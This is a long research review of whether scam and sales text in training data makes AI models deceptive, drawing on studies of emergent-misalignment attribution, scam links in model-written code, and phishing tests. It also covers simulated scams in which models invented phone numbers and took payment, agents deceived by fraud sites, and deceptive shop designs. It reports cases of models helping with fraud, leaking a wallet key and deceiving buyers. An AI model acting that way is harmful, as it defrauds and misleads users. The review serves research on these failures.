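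The influential examples also differed from model to model. For bad advice about cars, the correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Repeated runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. A study of Olmo might therefore identify documents that have little effect on ChatGPT, even if both models were trained on them.

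One of the 44 test questions comes from a user who is tempted to send money to a supposed Nigerian prince. A bad answer would leave the user exposed to someone else's fraud, which is different from the assistant committing fraud itself. The misalignment rates combine this question with all the others, so they are weak evidence about either kind of failure.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) comes slightly closer to the subject. It estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples affected a small Llama model's refusals, using 75 internal features, one of which responds to requests about illicit finance and evading fraud checks. However, its simplified account of refusals was right for only 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The experiment also concerns how the model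 responds when a user asks for help with fraud.

### Which web pages activate a bad persona

The most relevant attribution study is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). It examines which kinds of web page correspond to the internal features behind emergent misalignment, and whether training on those pages would cause the misalignment.

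The researchers used four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on good answers about the same subject. The harmful copies gave misaligned replies to between 17% and 35% of test prompts. The researchers then looked for features that were more active in the harmful copy than in the good one, and selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested bad conduct.

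To find out which features could cause misbehaviour, researchers artificially strengthened each one in a well-behaved model. About a fifth of the selected features produced coherent but misaligned answers. One of them, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Features picked at random almost never had such an effect.

Some of these features resemble fraudsters' tactics. One in Gemma 2 responds to deception and entrapment, including luring people under false pretences. When its activation was raised, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Another feature in the same model responds to forceful calls for urgent action, and 31% of answers were misaligned when it was raised. Those misaligned answers mostly rallied people to a cause, so the feature does not respond only to sales talk.

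Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly, on average, they activated each of 23 features that induce misalignment. The documents came from an open collection used for Olmo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. The companies behind the four models don't publish their training data, so this collection served as a substitute.

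The highest-ranked documents were mostly blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters. Many described villains, manipulation or domination, and some were first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking text on almost any subject.

Adult content was the closest link to a commercial genre. Few adult pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly. Some contained dark role-play or coercion, which matched the feature's subject. Others activated it through "the urgent call-to-action language typical of adult advertising". Casino pages use similar language, such as "Claim your free spins", so they might activate the same features. However, the researchers do not report on gambling, affiliate reviews or scam pages.

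Two choices make it hard to tell how much such pages matter. The collection had already gone through Olmo 3's filters, so few scam pages may have been left to find. The researchers also sorted the documents by topic, not format. Adding the format labels from Wettig and colleagues to the top-ranked documents would take little work and would show whether Product Page and Spam / Ads are more common there than in the whole sample.

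### Training on the pages that were found

High activation only shows that a feature responds to a page. To test whether such pages affect a model's behaviour, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that ranked high for one of three features. They kept the 1,000 that GPT-4o-mini scored highest for quality and harmful content, and turned each into a user question and answer in two ways. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives results at the highest learning rate, along with results for randomly chosen documents.

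| Training text | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, high-ranked documents | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human text, random documents | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic dialogues, high-ranked documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic dialogues, random documents | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

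Training on the human documents mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers it produced in any model or setting was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, where almost a third of answers made little sense. The synthetic dialogues had a clearer effect. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time after training on dialogues based on high-ranked documents, compared with 3.96% for dialogues based on random ones. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% at a lower learning rate with dialogues based on the documents found for Gemma 3.

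Human-written pages did not make an assistant coherently malicious, even when they were chosen because they strongly activate a bad persona, which is mildly reassuring about scam text. Wang and colleagues had similar results with faulty human-written answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic dialogues attach an existing persona to the model's role as assistant rather than teach it a new one. If so, scam pages could help form a fraudster persona in pretraining that has no visible effect until later training attaches it to the assistant. A short fine-tuning run on 1,000 documents cannot test this, because the persona would form in pretraining.

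The comparison with random documents is also uneven, because the researchers selected the high-ranked documents a second time for harmful content but used all 1,100 random documents they sampled. The extra harm could therefore come from the second selection, and a plain search for harmful text might have worked as well as the internal features. The 10.42% is 25 of 240 answers, all from one fine-tuned model that answered eight questions 30 times each. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the high-ranked documents as with the random ones. Vetter and colleagues caution that the statistical test behind this figure treats the answers as more independent than they are.

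The researchers acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. A page about a villain may activate a feature that the model learned from other text, and nobody outside the companies that train the models knows whether that page was in the training data. Filtering such pages out of pretraining, or adding more of them, would test the link directly, but this was beyond the researchers' budget.

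### Limits in pretraining

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026) that attribution could help developers choose training data, but only if they stop treating a single score as the answer to several questions. Developers may know which documents contributed to a behaviour without knowing what about them mattered. A plausible explanation of what mattered may fail to predict new cases. Even if removing the documents improves the model, the explanation that led to their removal could still be wrong.

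Coalson and colleagues experimented on a small model, trained on a billion tokens, that sometimes wrote toxic text. They ranked its training documents by their influence on toxicity. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

The scores had mixed toxic passages with other things, including common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. The experimenters then corrected the scores for influence on non-toxic text and looked for small clusters of high-scoring tokens. Suppressing only these tokens, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. The original scores had failed largely because whole documents were too large a unit.

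Whole documents may also be the wrong unit to score for commercial text. The news page in mC4 with gambling terms at the top and bottom was mostly ordinary journalism, and a fake shop may have accurate product descriptions and one false countdown. A score for the whole page would average the deceptive sentence with the rest. Scoring single sentences would avoid this, although fraud is harder to recognise from wording than toxicity is.

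A score calculated for the finished model can also misjudge the effect a page had early in pretraining. Matlin and colleagues point out that text which helped form an ability may add little later, while other text helps only after the model has learned enough to use it.

### Limits in reinforcement learning

When an assistant learns from rewards, its training data includes its own attempts at a task. If a sales assistant has learned to lie, a developer might want to know which rewarded pitches led it to do so. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the attempts that caused a behaviour when the cause is already known. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first saw ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which some early attempts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus.

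The bonus affected the behaviour. In an earlier and very similar set-up, removing the attempts with a bonus and retraining made the behaviour less frequent in all three runs, while removing the same number of random attempts made no difference. The attribution methods seemed to work at first, since about 40% of the attempts they ranked highest had a bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

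However, a ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well as the attribution methods and beat the best of them in two of three runs. The methods had mainly found the training steps that changed the model a lot, and could not identify which attempts within those steps were responsible. When Nautiyal scored individual attempts, the model's fluency on each one predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method.

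After a correction for fluency, the results changed from run to run. For one trained model, they reversed between two fresh samples of its own answers. Only the gradient of the trigger word itself, measured where the word occurred in real answers, gave a consistent signal in all three runs. This suggests scoring short passages instead of whole answers, much as the toxicity experiment did.

Using a single nonsense word is about the easiest behaviour to trace. Lying to customers is harder because it takes many forms, and an exaggerated claim about a watch case may share no words with a false claim about a refund. There is little reason to trust a trace of learned sales deception until the method has passed simpler controls, such as tracing a nonsense word.

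### A study that could settle something

A useful attribution study of fraud needs training data the researcher can see in full, a measure of dishonesty separate from style, and retraining to check the attribution scores. It could start from a public Olmo 3 base model and continue pretraining on a billion tokens. Most would be ordinary web text, and the rest would be divided equally among scam pages, honest sales pages, warnings about the same scams, and fiction about swindlers. The first three groups should cover the same products and services. Every model would then get the same post-training.

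The test prompts would give the assistant a fact and a reason to misstate it. For example, a hotel's instructions say that guests can cancel free of charge until 6 p.m., and that the hotel loses money on cancellations. A guest asks for the deadline. The answer "3 p.m." is false and favours the hotel, while "9 p.m." is equally false but favours the guest. The behaviour to trace would be

φ = log P("3 p.m." | prompt) − log P("9 p.m." | prompt)

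averaged over many businesses and with the times varied. Because the two answers have the same wording and are both wrong, this measure largely cancels out sales language and ordinary carelessness. It also works when the model seldom lies, since it uses probabilities and doesn't need an actual lie. It would not cover every kind of deception, so the researcher should also count false statements in free conversation.

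Before looking at any results, the researcher would choose at least two methods, such as influence functions and one based on the model's internal activity, and use them to score both passages and whole pages. The methods' rankings would have to beat three simple rankings, based on shared words, gradient size and fluency. The methods would also have to separate scam pages from pages that warn about scams, which the look-alike test suggests is difficult.

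The decisive step is to train new sets of models, one without the highest-scoring half of the scam pages, one without the lowest-scoring half, and one without any of them. The researcher would replace the removed pages with ordinary web pages and repeat each training run several times. If removing all the scam pages does not change the rate of lies, there is no effect to trace at this stage of training. Detecting a fall in that rate from 2% to 1% with 80% probability would take about 2,300 conversations per condition, and more if repeated runs differ.

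Suppose that scam pages score higher than warnings and honest advertising, and that removing the highest-scoring half reduces the model's lies more than removing the lowest-scoring half. If lies also decrease in prompts about businesses that none of the scam pages mention, that would be good evidence that the model learned a disposition from fraudulent text, as the persona account predicts. If they decrease only in prompts that resemble scam pages, the source-aware account fits better. If scam pages score high but removing them changes nothing, the methods have found pages that resemble the model's lies but did not cause them.

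Fiction about swindlers might score higher than any scam page. A researcher would then need to remove the fiction and retrain to check whether it influenced the model's behaviour. If retraining confirmed this, it would suggest that filtering spam does little to prevent deception. If retraining showed no effect, the conclusion would be narrower, because training a finished base model on another billion tokens cannot show how scam pages affected it during the trillions of tokens before.

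## Scam links in code written by deployed assistants

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT had written. The trader had asked for a script to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the victim published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, then a general one that used a legitimate software library. When the trader insisted on pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the wallet's private key to a scammer's web address. Anyone with that key controls all the money in the wallet. The script had errors, which the trader spent several more rounds fixing with ChatGPT's help. Within 30 minutes of running it, the trader lost everything in the wallet.

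Pump.fun had no official service for automated trading, and scammers had set up their own. Their documentation advertised an easy way to buy Solana tokens on pump.fun and contained the same keywords as the trader's request. They had posted it on GitHub, Medium and other sites that programmers use. A legitimate service would not have asked for the private key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction.

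heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the loss, attributed it to poisoned training data. That is probably wrong. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, a screenshot shows a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web. The scam domain was also only two months old. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, and if the trader was using that model, it could not have learned the address in training.

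Later models might learn it, though. The security company Netcraft investigated the same campaign in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* and found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. A crawler that stores those projects would collect the scam address from programmers who have no connection with the scammers.

### An audit that starts from scam sites

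Chen and colleagues tested whether models write scam addresses without searching the web. They started from two blocklists with about 307,000 entries and found 28,570 pages that were still online and had readable text. Language models wrote 265,114 coding requests based on these pages. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote a program for each request. The researchers extracted every web address from the programs and checked it with three detection services, including Google Safe Browsing. A program counted as malicious if any service flagged any address in it.

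On average, 4.2% of the programs were malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The model that wrote the requests seems to have mattered more than the one that wrote the code. When GPT-4o wrote the code, the rate was 3.54% with requests from Llama 4 Scout, 4.51% with its own and 5.94% with those from GPT-4o-mini. Given the same requests, the four code-writing models' rates differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

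The requests look like normal programming tasks but were written to lead a model to a scam site. The instructions for writing them asked for prompts "most likely to direct a large language model (LLM) to this specific webpage", using several keywords from the page. Some requests contained the site's address, and a model that writes code for that address will include it whether or not it was trained on the site. Requests that named a known scam address and misled all four models account for at least 18% of the malicious programs in the audit.

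The 4.2% is therefore not the rate for everyday coding. If one everyday request in a thousand resembled these and no others produced scam addresses, the everyday rate would be about 1 in 24,000. Nobody has measured what proportion of everyday requests resemble these, but it is probably higher for people who write cryptocurrency software.

### The prompts that misled every model

For a harder test, Chen and colleagues kept only the 3,150 requests (1.2%) for which all four models had written malicious programs. Of these, 1,991 included a known scam address. The researchers took a random 400 of those and all 1,159 others, then removed 182 that were not really coding tasks. This left 1,377 requests, 342 of which include a known scam address. About half concern cryptocurrency and related services, and the others cover subjects such as online shopping, investment and travel.

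They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Malicious programs, share of all requests | Refusals | Malicious programs, share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
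| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Refusals account for much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5's 126 incomplete answers, most of which were ordinary text instead of code, also lowered its rate. Every request came from a scam site, so the test can't show how often Gemini's strict filter would block legitimate work.

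These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the requests. GPT-4o's rate on the benchmark was 100% by definition, but it was 50% when Chen and colleagues ran the model again about two months later. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model, but the selection of requests could also explain some of the drop. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this, so requests chosen for a bad result in one run will tend to produce fewer bad results in the next.

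Either way, 50% is a fairer comparison for the newer models than 100%, and four of the seven came close to it. An earlier release with 1,559 requests gave similar rates for later models, from 12.7% to 43.8%, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that use malicious-code prompts. No other team appears to have repeated the audit on models released in 2026.

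### Safety filters and web search

Chen and colleagues also ran the malicious programs through safety filters that developers can add to an assistant. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails detected between 0% and 0.7% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. OpenAI's moderation service detected none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 8.4%. These filters classify the text they receive and don't look up addresses, so a program that sends a payment request to a scam site can look the same as one that sends it to a real shop.

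Web search helped more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, the share of malicious programs fell from 50% to 29%. In some of the remaining cases, the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam. Search can therefore prevent this kind of mistake, although it apparently caused the one in the wallet case.

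Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address against blocklists before the user sees the code. This would remove almost all the malicious programs in their test, because they used blocklists to decide which programs were malicious. It would work less well in practice, since a new scam site may not be on any list yet.

### Remembered, copied and invented addresses

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated the models' training data, but they did not search any training corpus for the addresses. A model can also produce a scam address by copying it from the request, or by inventing a plausible one that a scammer already owns or registers later.

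The strongest evidence for memorisation comes from scam domains that were missing from the blocklists the researchers started with. The maintainers of one blocklist confirmed and added 62 of them. A model is unlikely to hit on a live scam site by chance, so it may well have learned some of these addresses from web pages. The public summary of *Scam2Prompt* goes further, describing the 62 sites as having been in the models' "memory" for over a year. Showing this would require knowing when each domain was registered and whether the request already contained its name, but Chen and colleagues report neither for the 62 domains.

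Their worked example shows why the wording of the request matters. One scam page advertised a Bitcoin mixer, a service that pools coins to hide their origin. The request was for a script that uses the mixer, and it included the mixer's name, which ends in ".IO" and is itself a web address. All four original models wrote code that used that address or the same address with "api" in front. The researchers point out that this domain differs from the one on the blocklist, but the request still contained it. Grok's program included a comment that the address was an assumption and that the user should check it in the mixer's documentation.

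Requests that name a known scam address cannot explain the whole result. When those 342 requests are excluded, the seven newer models still wrote malicious programs for between 13.8% and 48.8% of the rest. But as the mixer example suggests, some of the remaining requests may contain a scam address that was not on the original lists.

A comparison of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 gives some evidence that models memorise scam addresses. When a request named a scam address, the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters produced scam links at almost the same rate, about 46%. On other requests, the rate was 31% for the smallest model and about 40% for the two larger ones. A model of any size should be able to copy an address easily, but a larger model can memorise more of them. The smallest model also wrote shorter programs with fewer addresses of any kind, which might explain some of the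 gap.

Chen and colleagues rely more on the agreement between models. All four original models produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains, nearly 60% of the average total per model. They argue that companies that collect data separately would still find the same scam sites on the public web. But all four models also received the same requests, some of which named the domains.

Different models can also invent the same nonexistent names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models on programming tasks and found 104 invented software package names that all five produced. In the scam audit, the full addresses overlapped less than the domains, with only 1,119 shared by all four models. In the mixer example, the models added different endings, such as "/v1" and "/api/v1". The models therefore seem to have guessed at least part of many addresses.

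### Invented addresses that become real

Criminals register web addresses that models have already invented. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test in which researchers gave two models 685,339 prompts about the websites and services of 913 well-known brands. They collected 2.1 million different addresses, of which about 37% led nowhere. Many of these used unregistered domains, about 250,000 in total, which the researchers monitored for new registrations.

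On 8 March 2026, for example, the models invented addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. A criminal registered the domain 23 days later and put up a fake version of the marketplace to steal card details. In another case, a criminal registered an invented postal domain after 51 days and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. Both models came out in 2025, so they could not have learned either scam from their training data. An auditor who checked only after the registration would have found a model producing the address of a live scam site and might have concluded that the model had memorised it.

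It is unclear whether these criminals got the names from a language model or thought of them independently. People and models may both tend to combine a bank's name with "business" or "login". In one case, a criminal registered such a domain on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 treats this as another domain that the models invented. The date is consistent with that explanation, but it rules out memorisation less firmly than the two postal cases do.

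When Unit 42 checked the 2.1 million addresses, 0.61% were malicious. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, 12–14% of the addresses from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were malicious. The figures are not directly comparable, because Unit 42 counted each address only once and used different models and detectors. Still, the source-aware account predicts this large gap, since Chen and colleagues built their requests from scam pages, whereas Unit 42 asked about legitimate brands.

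Whether a model remembers a name or invents one depends heavily on what was available during training. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested whether models could name the owners of code repositories, the online folders where programmers publish their projects. The models were wrong 0.9% of the time for repositories from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for those from 2025. In most tests on recent repositories, the model never gave the right owner.

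Researchers could help show whether models memorised scam addresses by sorting the domains by registration date and checking whether models write those registered before their training cutoff more often than those registered after it. The existing audit is weak evidence against memorisation. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout have later cutoffs than the two GPT models, so they could have learned more of the scam sites that were online in 2025, yet they generally wrote fewer malicious programs. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained on more scam text, which would weaken this evidence.

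More directly, researchers could repeat the audit with an open model such as Olmo and search its training data for every scam address it produced. If an address was in the training data but not in the request, the model probably memorised it.

### Wrong addresses in answers to ordinary questions

Netcraft's 2025 test used simpler questions than the scam audit. Its researchers asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. In one prompt, for example, the user said they had lost their bookmark. Alger (2025), in *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models*, summarised the result by saying that the models sent more than one in three people to a site unconnected with the brand.

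The data do not support that conclusion. The models named 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Each domain was counted once, so a wrong domain that appeared once counted as much as a correct one that appeared many times. The share of users who would get a wrong address could be much lower than 34%.

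None of the 97 domains was an active scam site, but a criminal could later register one of the unused ones. Netcraft also found that wrong addresses were more common for smaller banks and credit unions than for global brands, and suggests this is because the smaller institutions appear less often in training data. If so, many wrong addresses result from too little honest text about a business, and removing scam pages would not prevent them. A developer would need to add reliable information or have the assistant look up the address.

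Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, built 439,138 prompts from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and gave them to four GPT and Llama models. All four invented software packages, domains and GitHub accounts, and did so more often when the prompt asked them to recommend one. Telling a model to confirm that its packages existed and then rewrite the code cut the rate of invented packages by about half. The study shows that ordinary programming questions can produce unsafe references, but it does not give a rate for scam addresses learned in training.

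### Scam addresses and intent to deceive

Models probably memorise some scam addresses, though the audit can't show how many. Repeating a memorised address is not evidence that a model is inclined to defraud people.

The programs show little sign of concealment. In the wallet case, the code labelled the data it would send, including the private key. Grok's comment about checking the mixer's address would be odd in a program meant to deceive. These are only two examples, and a model could also deceive people without hiding anything in the code.

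A test of intent would need tasks where the model knows of both a legitimate service and a scam, and can tell them apart when asked. The audit did not include such tasks, and in the wallet case there was no official service to choose. Even in such a test, a model might write the scam address only because it failed to use what it knew, as the web agents in *ScamWorld* often did.

Researchers could use dead addresses as a control, comparing scam addresses with dead ones that appeared equally often in the training data and fit the request equally well. A careless model should produce both kinds at about the same rate. If it produced scam addresses more often, even though it could identify both kinds as wrong, carelessness alone would not explain the difference.

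## Fraud, manipulation and sales language in deployed assistants

An assistant that copies a scam address into a program has probably made a mistake. Writing a phishing email, inventing customer reviews for a shop or praising an unlicensed casino is closer to deception. Researchers and journalists have tested assistants for these three behaviours by varying the model, the request or the instructions from the operator (the business that deploys the assistant), but not the pretraining data. Their results can therefore show how much of the behaviour has a cause other than training text.

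### Helping with fraud

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported how six chatbots responded to requests for phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote one on request. The other five mostly refused when the purpose was clear, but complied when a reporter claimed to be a researcher or a novelist. The reporters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

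The 11% figure is a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots are, because the reporters picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen and sent no human-written emails for comparison. The refusals are more informative because they were so inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat, so it was evidently able to write the email when it refused.

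Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They gave 14 models series of twelve fixed prompts about romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. A grading model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost unaided). Only 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more, meaning they contained ready-to-use material. The figure was 22.5% for two models that other developers had fine-tuned to remove their safety guardrails.

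Removing guardrails probably teaches a model little about fraud, so these two models must have learned most of what they know about it earlier. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers did not test the same two models with their guardrails in place. But it suggests that models gain the knowledge in pretraining, though not necessarily from scam pages, and that post-training largely determines whether they will use it.

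### Running a scam

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested whether models would carry out a scam themselves. Squire told ten models to play someone giving away patio furniture online. The model had to discourage the buyer from collecting it and get them to send a delivery fee through a payment app, either $70 at once or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. The table shows the outcomes of 120 conversations per model.

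| Model | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 1 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 |
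| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides settled nothing.

A payment is weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem. The instructions don't state that the furniture doesn't exist or that the seller won't deliver it, so an honest seller who charges for delivery could have received almost the same instructions. The buyers were also unusually cooperative, since their instructions described the exchange as a simulation.

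The sellers' invented identities are stronger evidence. The guarded buyer would pay only if the seller seemed to be a real person whom the buyer could find again. The instructions contained no phone number, but the sellers made up 33. Kimi gave one in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and received the money in all 16. Nobody had told it to lie about this. But every invented number was in the 555 range used in fiction, so the models may have treated the exchange as fiction.

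Their private reasoning often supports that interpretation. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway. DeepSeek's reasoning in one of them was "This is roleplay. We comply." Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning said that it did intend to deliver the furniture. In these cases the models were following an operator's instructions, which explains most of the result without any influence from scam text. It explains the false phone numbers less well, because the models chose that method themselves.

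Differences between models also suggest that post-training shapes this behaviour. Grok was the most willing of the six chatbots in the Reuters test, but a year later a newer Grok refused in every conversation of Squire's test. The tests differ, and Grok's developer, xAI, may have changed its pretraining data. Still, the web is unlikely to have become clean enough in a year to explain the change, whereas a developer can teach a model to refuse a type of request fairly quickly. Google told Reuters that it had retrained Gemini after learning of the phishing tests.

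### Falling for fraud

Fraudulent messages can also deceive an assistant. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,141 fraudulent messages in English and Chinese. If a model asked for more information, it received up to three further messages, which added credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. The model acted as a helpful assistant giving advice in one version of the test and played the person who had received the message in the other.

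Most models did far worse when playing the recipient. GPT-4o recognised 77% of fake job advertisements as an assistant but 1% as the recipient, and Llama 3.1 405B recognised 86% and 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was least affected, at 98% and 74%. Each model has the same parameters with both prompts, so the drop must come from the prompt rather than a difference in training text, perhaps because the model was acting as an eager job seeker would.

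A weakness of the test is that every message was fraudulent, so a model that distrusted everyone would have scored 100%. The researchers also failed any model that was still asking for details after four rounds, although a careful person might do the same.

*ScamWorld* tested web agents on both scam and legitimate sites, and its results suggest that obedience to the user is a major reason agents fall for scams. Depending on the model, agents took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of scam sites, but they identified 97% of the scam sites as scams when asked directly. Of 354 deceived agents that had expressed some concern, 317 gave the user's request as a reason for continuing. For example, agents treated a user's spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. *ScamWorld* notes that the stated reasons may not be the real causes.

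The agents also went through with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers may have trained models to protect passwords but not to question payments. General carelessness caused by more scam text in pretraining would not obviously explain such a large gap.

### Deceptive designs in shop pages

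ChatGPT has added deceptive designs to web pages without being explicitly asked for them. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. They first asked for a product overview or a checkout page, and then for changes that would increase sales or newsletter sign-ups. These later requests were worded neutrally, for example "we need to get more people to buy our product". All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design, such as a countdown timer or fake customer reviews, and the average was five. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer during the study, and only four participants expressed concern about the results.

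A false countdown on a shoe shop's page is much like the false deadline that the hotel's assistant gives a guest, but these users had set a sales goal. Some of the fake reviews may also have been harmless placeholders, since a shop that doesn't exist has no real customers to quote.

Krauß and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT learned these designs from existing websites, but they did not test this. They cite a survey of 11,000 shopping sites that found deceptive designs on at least 11.1%. If ChatGPT had simply imitated a typical shop, most of the 20 websites should have had none, unless the survey missed a great many. The request for higher sales more likely led ChatGPT to apply marketing advice. Its proposals relied on urgency, scarcity and social proof (showing that other people have bought the product), all common subjects in sales guides. A model could learn these methods from respectable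 business websites without training on any scam pages.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the operator's instructions to four models, which wrote 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as shopping carts and membership cancellation forms. A third of the requests included business goals such as "Maximize sales and revenue", a third included principles of good design for users, and a third included neither. Four designers then checked the results for deceptive elements.

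| Instructions | Parts with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Principles of good design for users | 46.7% |
| No goal | 52.5% |
| Business goals | 68.3% |

Giving the models a business goal raised the rate of deceptive designs by about 16 percentage points, with no change in training. But the models produced deceptive designs in more than half of the parts even without a stated goal. Operator instructions cannot explain that, and training text is a plausible cause.

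Chen and colleagues compared their results with the survey of 11,000 sites to see whether the models use the same tricks as real shops.

| Type of deceptive design | Share in the models' designs | Share in human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through layout, colour or missing information | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forcing an extra step, such as registration | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Social pressure, such as urgency or fear of loss | 14.0% | 91.0% |
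| Making it hard to go back or cancel | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Hiding or delaying information | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The two mixtures are so different that the models were probably not just reproducing what shops do. However, some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. They had each model explain its design, and if the explanation was that a button was red to create urgency, they could count the colour as deceptive. They had no such explanations for the human designs. The models also wrote separate parts of pages, which have less room for customer testimonials than whole pages.

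The definition of deception was also broad. The most common problem was using colour to encourage action, followed by missing information, such as no privacy policy on a sign-up form. Many of these designs are much milder than a false deadline, so the 52.5% is not a rate of lying.

*DarkBench* (2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour in conversation, with another model judging the answers. The prompts were designed to draw out the behaviour, so the results cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Finding out whether it came from pretraining would also require testing the corresponding base models.

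### Assistants with a reason to lie

A deployed assistant often works for a business whose interests differ from the customer's. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test very similar to the hotel example. The model works in customer service for a fictional institution. A real law or policy entitles the customer to one outcome, but the institution would prefer another. The model's instructions include an incentive but no order to lie. Because a written rule determines what the customer is entitled to, researchers can identify a false claim without judging its tone. Running this test on two models, one trained with scam pages and one without, would come close to measuring whether those pages make a model more willing to deceive customers for a business's benefit.

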